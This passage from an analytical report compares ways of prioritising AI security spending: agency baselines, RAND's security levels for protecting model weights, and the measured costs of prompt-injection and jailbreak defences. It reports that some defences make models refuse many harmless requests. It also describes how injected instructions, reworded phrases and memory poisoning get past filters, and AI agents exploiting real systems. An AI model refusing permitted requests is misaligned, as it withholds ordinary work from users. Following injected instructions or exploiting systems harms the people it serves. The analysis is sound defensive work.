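The measures do not match exactly. For example, CISA's privilege goal covers every account and process, while the Australian strategy covers administrators. The difference in cost is more surprising because CISA rates the broader measure as less costly. The agencies also use different scales, and the Australian table gives no monetary amounts for its grades. An organisation can rely on the ratings where the agencies agree, such as the high cost of backups and the low cost of blocking spoofed mail, but it needs its own estimate for restricting privileges.

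Ratings also age. The Australian list still advises uninstalling Flash, a browser plug-in that Adobe stopped supporting at the end of 2020.

### What the AI guidance leaves open

Comparable ratings for AI measures would be very useful to the company with the mail assistant, but the main government guidance does not include them. The UK's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice sets out baseline provisions under 13 principles. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a companion that the government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos, gives examples of how to meet the provisions in four situations: an organisation building a chatbot on somebody else's model, a software company adapting a model to detect fraud, a provider of a large language model, and a small organisation developing an open-access one.

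The guide often adjusts its advice to an organisation's resources. One provision calls for training developers in secure coding for AI, which a small organisation can do by referring to existing guidelines in its coding standards and using code reviews and mentoring. A large organisation should review its AI security training at least once a year, but a small one can keep a log of significant developments and discuss them with staff.

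Some of Sotiropoulos's suggestions would save money, such as considering a simpler, task-specific algorithm when a chatbot only has to summarise text or judge whether a comment is positive. Sotiropoulos recommends this because a large language model brings extra complexity and risk. An organisation that doesn't use one also avoids the cost of defending it.

The guide does not rate the cost or impact of its measures for these provisions. The closest it comes to setting priorities is in its wording, as some provisions use "shall" and others "should". For example, organisations "shall" include AI security content in staff training and "should" spread updates through several channels. For the fraud-detection company, Sotiropoulos suggests scoring risks on a standard template and using the totals to set priorities, which leaves the ranking to the company.

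The European standards body ETSI also based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the Code. Sotiropoulos wrote the guide for users of both documents, so a company that uses the guide to follow the specification still has to choose among the same unranked examples. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains does not rank its measures either.

A company could fill the gap by applying CISA's entry criteria itself. Stripping invisible characters from mail is clear, cheap and easy to test, although it stops only one way of hiding an instruction. The phrase filter is just as clear and cheap, but it has not been shown to work against an attacker who rewords the instruction. Requiring demonstrated value keeps this approach from recommending every familiar measure. For many AI mitigations, that criterion is the hardest to judge, since a measure can be popular without being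 effective. The two-model rebuild would probably stay off the list for the same reason as zero trust.

### Evidence for baseline measures

CISA (2025) examined adoption of its original goals among 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in its vulnerability scanning service between August 2022 and August 2024. It found the greatest effect in the healthcare, water, communications and government sectors.

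The sample is large, but comparing organisations before and after they adopt a set of goals cannot show how much of a change the goals caused. Suppose the average enrolled organisation began with ten known vulnerabilities exposed to the internet and ended with six. If similar organisations outside the programme went from ten to seven over the same period, the programme would account for one of the four fixes. Without that comparison, all four would seem to be due to the programme.

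Organisations that sign up for scanning may already take security more seriously than others. The service also alerts them to flaws, so they might fix those flaws without reading the goals. An external scan cannot show whether administrators use separate accounts or whether fewer attacks succeed. A stronger study would introduce the goals to comparable organisations at different times and count security incidents.

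More recent support comes from investigations of attacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers combining cheap AI models with software built for testing defences to find and exploit weaknesses automatically. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found that none of the weaknesses was new.

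Johnson also reports a case, described by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker gave an AI agent rudimentary instructions to target a healthcare organisation in Argentina. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection vulnerability, a flaw with a well-known remedy. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes a similar pattern in incidents over the summer, when models from four large AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

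This evidence supports the claim that attackers use known weaknesses, but it mainly covers attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI systems, so it is little help in estimating how often attackers use prompt injection. Defenders are also more likely to notice crude attacks than careful ones. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports an NCSC warning that current tools are noisy and future ones may be stealthier.

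The evidence is weaker on affordability. The NCSC judged that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but the measures it had in mind included zero trust, which CISA considers too difficult for its baseline. CISA rates even fixing known vulnerabilities, the most obvious remedy, as high-cost and complex to implement. Australia's ratings list high upfront and maintenance costs for patching applications. In some of the most important cases, then, the established measure is not the affordable one. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed.

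Established measures may also be getting more expensive. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The recommended response was the familiar one of exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. The Australian list, by contrast, allows 48 hours for the most dangerous vulnerabilities. Patching within hours requires staff on call and faster testing, so an organisation that met last year's standard may have to pay more for the same measure.

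### Whether a baseline for ordinary IT suits an AI system

The main objection is that agencies designed these baselines for ordinary IT. CISA says its ratings for cost, impact and ease apply mainly to IT infrastructure and do not necessarily extend to other environments. It was referring chiefly to operational technology, the systems that control physical machinery, but the same caution applies to AI. According to an earlier FAQ on CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, the version current at the time did not explicitly address AI, and none of the 34 goals in version 2.0 is specific to it.

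A company could meet every goal and its mail assistant could still receive a malicious instruction in an ordinary message. Settings that reject mail with a forged sender would not help if the attacker wrote from a genuine account. Antivirus software looks for harmful code, which an instruction in plain English does not contain. Strong passwords would not help either, because the attacker never logs in to the company's systems.

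The company also cannot assume that CISA's ratings hold for the goals that do apply. Removing unused access on a file server costs little. But the assistant is useful because it can search an employee's whole mailbox and send messages. If the company stops it from writing to outsiders, employees must send those messages themselves. Limiting its privileges may be cheap to configure but create extra work for employees, an indirect cost that the ratings "low" and "simple" do not reflect.

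Supporters of baselines can argue that an AI-enabled application is still mostly ordinary software. It has user accounts, permissions, databases and components from other companies, and an attacker can use any of them without attacking the model. Someone with an employee's stolen password can log in and read the employee's email directly, though multi-factor authentication makes this harder. An inventory of systems, which CISA rates low for cost and high for impact, would help the organisations in DSIT's interviews that did not know they were using AI. A company that rents its AI assistant can require the supplier by contract to report security incidents, which is another of CISA's goals.

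Baseline measures can also limit the damage from attacks they do not prevent. If the assistant's account cannot reach the payroll files, a successful injection cannot extract them. Restricting privileges therefore lowers *H* for prompt injection without changing *p*, and it works however the attacker words the instruction.

The strength of this reply depends on where a company's losses are likely to come from. If ordinary intrusions account for $400,000 of its expected loss and prompt injection for $50,000, the company should deal with passwords, patches and permissions before rebuilding its assistant. For a start-up whose only product is an agent that reads strangers' mail, the proportions could be reversed, and working through all 34 goals first would delay the measures it needs most. The start-up should still restrict the agent's privileges early, but it has good reason to begin the redesign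 before finishing the rest of the list.

CISA describes its goals as a minimum, and it chose them for threats common across many sectors. A developer can meet all of them and still be poorly protected against a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal its model weights.

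## The case for letting the expected attacker set the requirement

A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service can start from the attacker instead of the budget. It decides which attacker it must stop and which measures that would take, then looks for the cheapest way to put all of them in place. If a measure is unaffordable or doesn't exist yet, the developer tries to make it cheaper or pays somebody to develop it. Under the other two approaches, it would leave that measure out.

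Letting the expected attacker set the requirement is most persuasive where a single theft or act of sabotage would be very damaging and impossible to undo. The standard example is the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. A thief could run such a model for about half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, whereas a company that underprotects its mail assistant can learn from the first incident and spend more before the next.

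A determined thief also looks for whichever route is still open. Suppose a thief can reach the weights through the network, through an employee or by breaking into the data centre, and each route independently has an 80% chance of success. The developer can buy three measures, each cutting the chance on one route to 5%. The table shows the results against a thief who tries all three routes.

| Measures bought | Chance of theft | Reduction from the latest measure |
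|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – |
| One | 96% | 3 points |
| Two | 82% | 14 points |
| Three | 14% | 68 points |

The last measure achieves four times as much as the other two together, so a firm that judged each purchase separately might stop after the first or buy none. In the Gordon–Loeb model, by contrast, every extra dollar achieves less than the one before. RAND makes the same point as this example, without numbers, when it says that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

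A firm could also avoid this mistake by comparing complete plans, as people who rank by cost already recommend. But it would then have to estimate the probability of a state attack and put a value on the harm, much of which would fall on people outside the company. RAND accepts that organisations can reasonably set their own requirements when the losses are mainly theirs, but it sees a problem when the consequences reach the wider public, because security teams deciding alone can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough.

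### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then developed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in four steps:

1. It sorted attackers into five classes by their staff, time, money and existing infrastructure.
2. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins. Most had already occurred in real attacks on other systems.
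3. It asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
4. It assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack in question, then revised the lists with the experts.

If an attack scores 1 for amateurs, opportunists and criminals but 3 for state agencies, its countermeasure belongs in SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

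Each level includes everything below it. The table gives each attacker's maximum resources and some of the measures that RAND adds at that level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
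| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

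Insiders have less money and expertise than crime syndicates but already have access. RAND puts the two in one class because a robust defence against either takes comparable investment. Zero trust, which CISA left off its baseline as too difficult for small organisations, appears at each of RAND's security levels from SL1 to SL4, with stricter versions at higher levels.

The feasibility scores are weaker evidence than the finished levels may suggest. Each score is a rough average of opinion about a single operation against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. It helps a developer decide which attacks to address, but it doesn't show how well the SL4 measures would stop them. For that, the developer has only the experts' judgement. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, and the leading states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year. A state that made 20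 independent attempts on one developer, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND does not specify which level a developer needs. Someone still has to estimate how much harm a theft would do and judge who would attempt it, but these estimates can be coarser, because choosing among five classes of attacker takes less precision than calculating *pH* − *p*′*H*′ for every measure.

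The company with the mail assistant could not use the benchmarks directly, because RAND left out forms of prompt injection that do not help anyone steal weights. It could still use RAND's classes of attacker. A professional with several weeks and $10,000 could easily reword a blocked phrase, so the phrase filter would fail the requirement however little it cost.

### What was out of reach in 2024

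RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in SL4, was not ready for production use, although many experts considered it feasible in the near term.

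Most commercial models have to be online to serve customers, so they are difficult to isolate. RAND recommended developing a counterpart to the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without releasing it. The AI version would run the model and return its answers while keeping the weights inside. RAND excluded measures from SL5 if they needed novel research or their feasibility was unknown. It considered SL5 possible in principle, but nobody had demonstrated it.

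The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, especially where a measure would hurt productivity. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer reduced the number of people who had access to somewhere in the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds weights. Supporters thought such limits were very useful and easy to work under, while critics thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

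### Lead time as a reason for priority

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has since tried to make SL5 achievable. Its members are engineers and security specialists, including security staff from leading AI companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

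A long lead time is a reason to start a measure early, regardless of how much risk the measure removes per dollar. Starting early is worthwhile if the probability that the developer will need the measure, multiplied by the loss from having to wait for it, exceeds the extra cost of starting now. Suppose a shielded building takes three years, and preparing the site early costs $100 million. If there is a 25% chance that the developer will need the building, and a late start would then cost it $1 billion, preparing early avoids an expected loss of $250 million, which is more than the $100 million cost. A new access rule that takes a month to introduce can wait, even if it removes more risk per dollar.

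For Thiergart and colleagues, the measures with long lead times are mainly buildings, hardware and the organisation's own capabilities:

- **Chips.** The processors that run AI models must be able to keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt data passing between them and resist tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before a chip goes into production. A customer who asks once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.
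- **Buildings.** Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure. Builders should include shielding against the radio signals that equipment gives off, as far as practicable, from the start. The draft prohibits windows except where safety codes require them.
- **Staff.** Developers need a vetting system with five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A developer cannot recruit, screen and train enough of them in a few weeks.

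Developers also have to design the network early. Under the draft, the whole SL5 network is physically disconnected from outside networks. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in 23 days at one megabyte a second, but would need more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. The slower limit would still let through about 1,700 words of text a second, enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, so a developer that trains one model across several sites might have to reorganise its training or stop splitting it between sites.

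Thiergart and colleagues leave open several questions, some of which could determine whether SL5 is achievable. They do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links from a state attacker, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time. They also require developers to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledge that existing detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Early spending preserves the option of SL5 only if researchers also solve these problems.

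The draft addresses productivity mainly by limiting the strictest rules to a small area. Inside an enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models can run experimental code without full human review if it stays in a confined environment. Developers can also reduce the traffic leaving an enclave by sending out only a model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning.

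The isolated network cannot serve outside customers, which for most companies would be a prohibitive indirect cost. Thiergart and colleagues' main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, because they expect more of the value of that developer's model to come from internal use than from customers. The case for SL5 is much weaker for a developer whose income depends on selling access to the model it wants to protect.

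The plan could still come too late. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present course will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A rival may gain more from knowing how a developer trains its models than from a copy of one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's method to this knowledge, with the help of 20 experts. It lists 44 attacks, including 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones, such as reading somebody's screen over their shoulder or drawing information out of them in conversation.

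Ideas are harder to contain than weights. Weights are too large to memorise or pass on by word of mouth, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, but an overheard phone call may be enough to give away an important technique. The main defence is therefore to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know everything. At the second level, teams do this informally. At the fourth, encryption separates groups of staff, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

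These levels are cumulative as well, and each also includes the measures for protecting weights at the same level. Daily work changes little at first:

| Level for insights | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Minimal burden, mostly standard good practice |
| 3 | Noticeable constraints, similar to those at security-conscious defence contractors |
| 4 | Screening on leaving secure areas, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
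| 5 | No remote work on protected insights, vetted staff, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already have the measures in the first two levels, though they did not survey companies to check. If they are right, a developer preparing for attacks by a state and a company following CISA's baseline would start with many of the same measures. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, so a developer worried about spies still has good reason to fix these weaknesses first.

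The disagreement with supporters of baselines is therefore about what to do after the basics, and when to start. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next. But if a developer has to climb several levels within a few years, RAND recommends starting the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel.

A developer can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting weights at level 4 and insights at level 2, if the weights are the more likely target. This could avoid a lot of disruption, because level 4 for insights restricts what researchers may publish and where they may travel. Others are also working on the intermediate levels. The agenda for NIST's July workshop on data-centre security (NIST, 2026) listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 as well as one on the SL5 draft.

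### What the higher levels cost

The documents behind this approach contain very few cost estimates, although the approach depends on making the required measures affordable. RAND does not price its levels, and reports only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next and that some of the work may take years. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what their measures would cost a developer or how much they would slow its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities to take years and call them a substantial investment, but do not price the levels.

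The only large figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national programme by Nevo, one of the leaders of RAND's 2024 study. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars, but this figure doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the data centre itself. If an SL5 facility cost $20 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power cost $15 billion, security would account for $5 billion. Nobody has published such a comparison using real costs.

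Indirect costs could be larger still. If security rules reduce research output by a tenth, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research loses about $1 billion of work each year. Responding to an attack also costs money, because stopping a system to investigate leaves expensive processors idle. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that this expense complicates decisions about containment, and that monitoring methods designed for ordinary IT may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems.

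Defenders can't work out what they must spend from attackers' budgets. A state that has developed a way into a common browser can reuse it against many targets, so RAND warns that one more attack may cost far less than developing the method did. A defender's isolated network, meanwhile, may block many expensive attacks at once. Developers need estimates of their own costs, which they could get from small pilot facilities of the kind Nevo proposes.

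### Competition between developers

Critics expect companies to refuse any security measure that would make them fall behind their rivals. Nevo largely agrees that the market works this way. A company that invests heavily in security when its rivals don't will fall behind, and it bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model. For example, a foreign power might plant a hidden flaw in the model for use in a future war, without affecting the company's profits in peacetime.

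Recent evidence is consistent with this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and objected that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had said that state attackers using previously unknown vulnerabilities were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to do so.

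Supporters of the approach have two main replies. One is to ask developers only to prepare for SL5 at first. A developer can design a secure building or specify a safer chip without working under SL5 rules today, and Nevo argues that keeping the option open does not in itself slow AI progress. This preparation still costs money, but far less than operating at SL5 for years before anybody needs it.

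The other reply is that a common requirement would remove most of the disadvantage. If two rivals each lose 5% of their research output to the same rules, neither gains on the other. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore want the U.S. government to treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. A national rule would not bind foreign competitors, so U.S. companies would still lose some ground to them, but a company could lose its whole lead if a foreign rival stole its weights.

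The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on companies to adopt the highest security levels voluntarily, but it isn't evidence that a lower level would stop the attacker. A developer that chooses SL3 for competitive reasons should at least acknowledge that it has accepted the risk of theft by a state.

### Whether any defence stops a determined state

Other critics doubt that any affordable set of measures would work. Some experts RAND consulted claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others believed the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker. RAND also lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

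Under RAND's definition, an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop "most" top-priority operations, so some might succeed. Forcing an attacker to mount a top-priority operation is still useful. Leading states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful at top priority, so a developer at SL4 makes a state choose between the developer's weights and other important targets.

Protection that only delays a theft can also be useful. If a state could build an equivalent model itself in a year, extending the theft from one month to eighteen makes it almost pointless. Such a delay is more realistic for model weights than for a password or a short document because the weights are so large. But it depends on strict limits on outgoing data, and on the model remaining much larger than the results that researchers need to take out.

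Incomplete protection may also be worth having. Nevo expects each part of the proposed programme to improve security even if the government does nothing else. The example of the three routes does not contradict this, because that thief tried all of them. A weaker attacker might know only one route, and closing it would stop that attacker completely, though it might achieve very little against a state.

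Counting past attacks can't settle the question. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Realistic tests would provide better evidence. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers use undisclosed vulnerabilities, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials to attack important AI systems. If the hackers kept succeeding against a facility built to SL5, the critics would have a much stronger case.

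A developer that reached this conclusion before training a model could still keep the model offline, limit its capabilities or decide not to build it. If the developer ranked mitigations by cost instead, it would still get a list of worthwhile purchases, and could buy everything on it without asking whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

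## What AI mitigations cost in use

All three approaches depend on what mitigations cost. If the costs are large and lasting, an organisation has to ration its mitigations. If they are small, or soon will be, it can more easily base the requirement on the attacker it expects. In recent measurements, the extra computing ranges from almost nothing to about five times the original amount. It is easy to measure and is quickly becoming cheaper. Costs to users, such as waiting and wrongly blocked requests, can be much larger, but researchers measure them less often.

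### Adding up the cost

For a mitigation that acts on requests to an AI system, the yearly cost *c* is

*c* = *F*/*Y* + *M* + *N*(*k* + *tw* + *fb* + *u*).

- *F* is the set-up cost, including any loss from a delayed launch, and *Y* is the number of years the mitigation stays in use.
- *M* is yearly upkeep, such as testing, updates and staff who read alerts.
- *N* is the number of requests a year.
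- *k* is the cost of extra computing for each request.
- *t* is the delay for each request in seconds, and *w* is the cost of a second of the user's time.
- *f* is the share of requests that the mitigation wrongly blocks, and *b* is the average cost of one such block.
- *u* is the average value lost per request because the system answers less well or can no longer do part of the job.

Suppose the company with the mail assistant has 200 employees, who each send 20 messages a day on 250 days a year, for a total of a million messages a year. If each confirmation takes seven seconds and staff time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, the delay costs $70,000 a year. If the company also spends $20,000 on building the feature, uses it for four years and pays $5,000 a year for upkeep, direct costs add only $10,000 a year. The total is $80,000 a year, the figure assumed for confirmation in the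 earlier table of returns.

The set-up cost per request depends on the number of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a set of filters for Anthropic that cost $95,000, mostly in rewards to outsiders who tried to get past the filters. Spread over a billion requests, that is about a hundredth of a cent each. A company with a million requests would pay 9.5 cents each for the same test, which is more than it pays for confirmation.

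### Rare attacks and wrongly blocked requests

When attacks are rare, it is easy to underestimate how many of the requests a filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose ten requests in a million are attacks, and a filter blocks 90% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate requests. It blocks nine attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks.

The filter may still be worth having. Let *r* be the share of requests that are attacks, *q* the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *h* the loss from one successful attack. Leaving other costs aside, the filter pays for itself if

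*rqh* > (1 − *r*)*fb*.

In the example, the filter is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 111 times as much as a wrongly blocked request. If each wrong block wastes $2 of an employee's time, the attack must cost more than about $222. A changed payment instruction to a supplier could easily cost that much, but a prank would not. If each wrong block loses a $50 sale, the threshold rises to about $5,600.

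The same arithmetic can be used to compare improvements to the filter. Raising its catch rate from 90% to 100% would stop one more attack. Halving its rate of wrong blocks would spare 500 legitimate requests, worth $1,000 at $2 each. If an attack costs less than $1,000, reducing wrong blocks is worth more.

A company could also reduce the cost of each wrong block by having the assistant ask the employee to confirm a suspicious message instead of rejecting it. Confirming about 1,009 flagged messages at seven cents each would cost roughly $71, compared with $70,000 for confirming every message. The saving depends on the employee recognising the nine attacks among the thousand false alarms.

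### Extra computing and delay

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest collection of cost data on prompt injection in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 41 papers that propose mitigations. They count 33 papers whose mitigations add computation. Of these mitigations, 18 add another language model and five add a smaller trained model. The count also includes four that retrain the main model, which adds computation once, at set-up, rather than on every request. Most of the mitigations in the other eight papers change only the wording or layout of the prompt.

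Wang and colleagues then ran eight mitigations on agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and compared each with the same agent unprotected. Four of the eight rearranged, marked or reworded the text that the model read. These stayed within about 8% of the unprotected agent on time and tokens, but gave little protection. The other four acted on what the agent could do, with much more varied results:

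| Mitigation | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's request. Both Task Shield and Melon are slow because the agent has to wait while they call a model again to supervise it. Suppose a million input tokens cost $1 and a million output tokens cost $4. The unprotected agent used about 4,500 input and 470 output tokens per task, which would cost 0.64 cents. Task Shield would raise this to 1.31 cents, adding about $6,750 over a million requests.

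The delay could cost far more than the computing. If an unprotected request takes ten seconds, Task Shield adds about 21 seconds. When an employee waits for the answer, that extra time costs the company 21 cents, or about $210,000 over a million requests, which is some 30 times the cost of the computing. The delay costs almost nothing if the employee does other work in the meantime, so the company needs to know how people use the assistant before it can judge whether Task Shield is expensive.

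Progent and the tool filter appear to save time. Progent restricts an agent's actions according to rules that people can write, and Wang and colleagues attribute its speed to refusing suspicious tasks before the agent finishes them. But its utility on harmless tasks fell below 30%. A company that measured only delay would record the early refusals as a benefit. The result comes from outside testers, who don't have the designers' incentive to choose flattering conditions. However, outsiders may write poor rules for somebody else's system, and a company that wrote rules for its own tasks might lose less utility.

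*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured energy use, applying 11 mitigations to six small open models. These mitigations address jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving forbidden answers, so the results are only a rough guide to prompt injection. SmoothLLM, which makes several altered copies of a request and has the model answer each one, used the most time and energy. Both rose to about six times their usual level on all six models.

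Zhang and colleagues also list LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks answers, among the mitigations with the largest overhead, but their measurements show a less serious problem. On Meta's Llama 3.1, LlamaGuard raised input tokens from 67 to 789 per request but left output tokens, delay and energy almost unchanged. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, LlamaGuard would add about 34% to the bill, while SmoothLLM would multiply it by six. A total token count would hide much of this difference, because models process input much faster than they generate output.

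None of the eight mitigations that Wang and colleagues tested isolates the model from untrusted text in the way the two-model design does, so their tests do not measure the cost of rebuilding an agent that way. They class seven of the 41 mitigations, such as the two-model design, as requiring a large change to the agent's structure, and 22 as separate components that can be added to an existing agent. *F* is therefore likely to be high for isolation, whatever happens to *k*. The main problem with isolation, according to the review, is that it prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

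### Lost usefulness

Some tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. An employee might ask the mail assistant to book a parking space by following the instructions in a message from the building manager. An assistant that never lets outside text influence its actions cannot do this. Wang and colleagues conclude that 34 of the 41 mitigations cannot handle such tasks without human help. None of the five existing benchmarks they examined included such tasks, so a mitigation can get a perfect utility score on a published benchmark and still disable a feature that customers use every day.

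The size of this loss depends on the product. If 2% of the mail assistant's requests are of this type and each saves an employee a minute, losing them adds 20,000 minutes of work a year, worth $12,000 at the wage assumed above. A coding agent that works from other people's instructions all day might lose most of its value.

Detectors can also interrupt ordinary tasks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an AgentDojo benchmark result in which, with no attacker present, a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, a drop of about two fifths.

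Bhowmik's own experiment found much lower costs. It concerned memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an assistant stores and later retrieves as fact. Bhowmik ran only harmless conversations, because those make up almost all of an assistant's traffic. The conversations contained 750 turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik ran every condition three times, keeping everything the same except the mitigation:

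| Mitigation | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for typical attack phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check who wrote each turn | 0% | Nothing |
| Have a model judge each turn before storing it | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Have a model judge each memory on retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories judged |

No mitigation detectably reduced the accuracy of the assistant's answers. But the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so a real loss of two points, or 20,000 more wrong answers per million questions, could have gone unnoticed. The blocking rates are also uncertain. The phrase search blocked none of the 750 turns, but even if the turns were independent, this would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, four times the rate of wrong blocks in the earlier example. A security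 team whose colleagues discuss attack phrases by mail would probably see a higher rate than Bhowmik did.

Accuracy also did not reflect most of the retrieval check's effects. The check withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, with the author deciding four unclear cases, and found that only two had been withheld justifiably. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The assistant usually had enough other memories to answer anyway. The same check could do more harm in a system with fewer memories to draw on.

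An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that this check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the protected assistant used a different model from the unprotected one. When Bhowmik separated the two effects, changing the model accounted for 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance. A company can make the same mistake if it adds a mitigation and upgrades its model in the same week. It can avoid this by switching the mitigation on and off with everything else unchanged.

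In tests by Zhang and colleagues, these losses depended heavily on the model. Self-Defend, which examines the user's intention before answering, left Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems at 81%, but a Mistral model's accuracy fell from 55% to 1%. Self-Defend also led the Mistral model to refuse 68% of harmless everyday requests outright, compared with 4% for Llama. A published utility loss is therefore weak evidence about any model the researchers did not test, including the larger commercial models that most companies use.

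A mitigation can also preserve accuracy while making a system refuse far more harmless requests. One of the lowest-overhead mitigations that Zhang and colleagues tested rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. On Llama, it added about 8% to the delay and left mathematics scores unchanged. But across the six models, 43% to 45% of harmless everyday requests were refused outright, up from less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues say such filters are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they preserve accuracy and speed. That advice is hard to accept for a product that has to answer ordinary questions, unless a looser threshold would remove most of the refusals.

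### How fast a cost can fall

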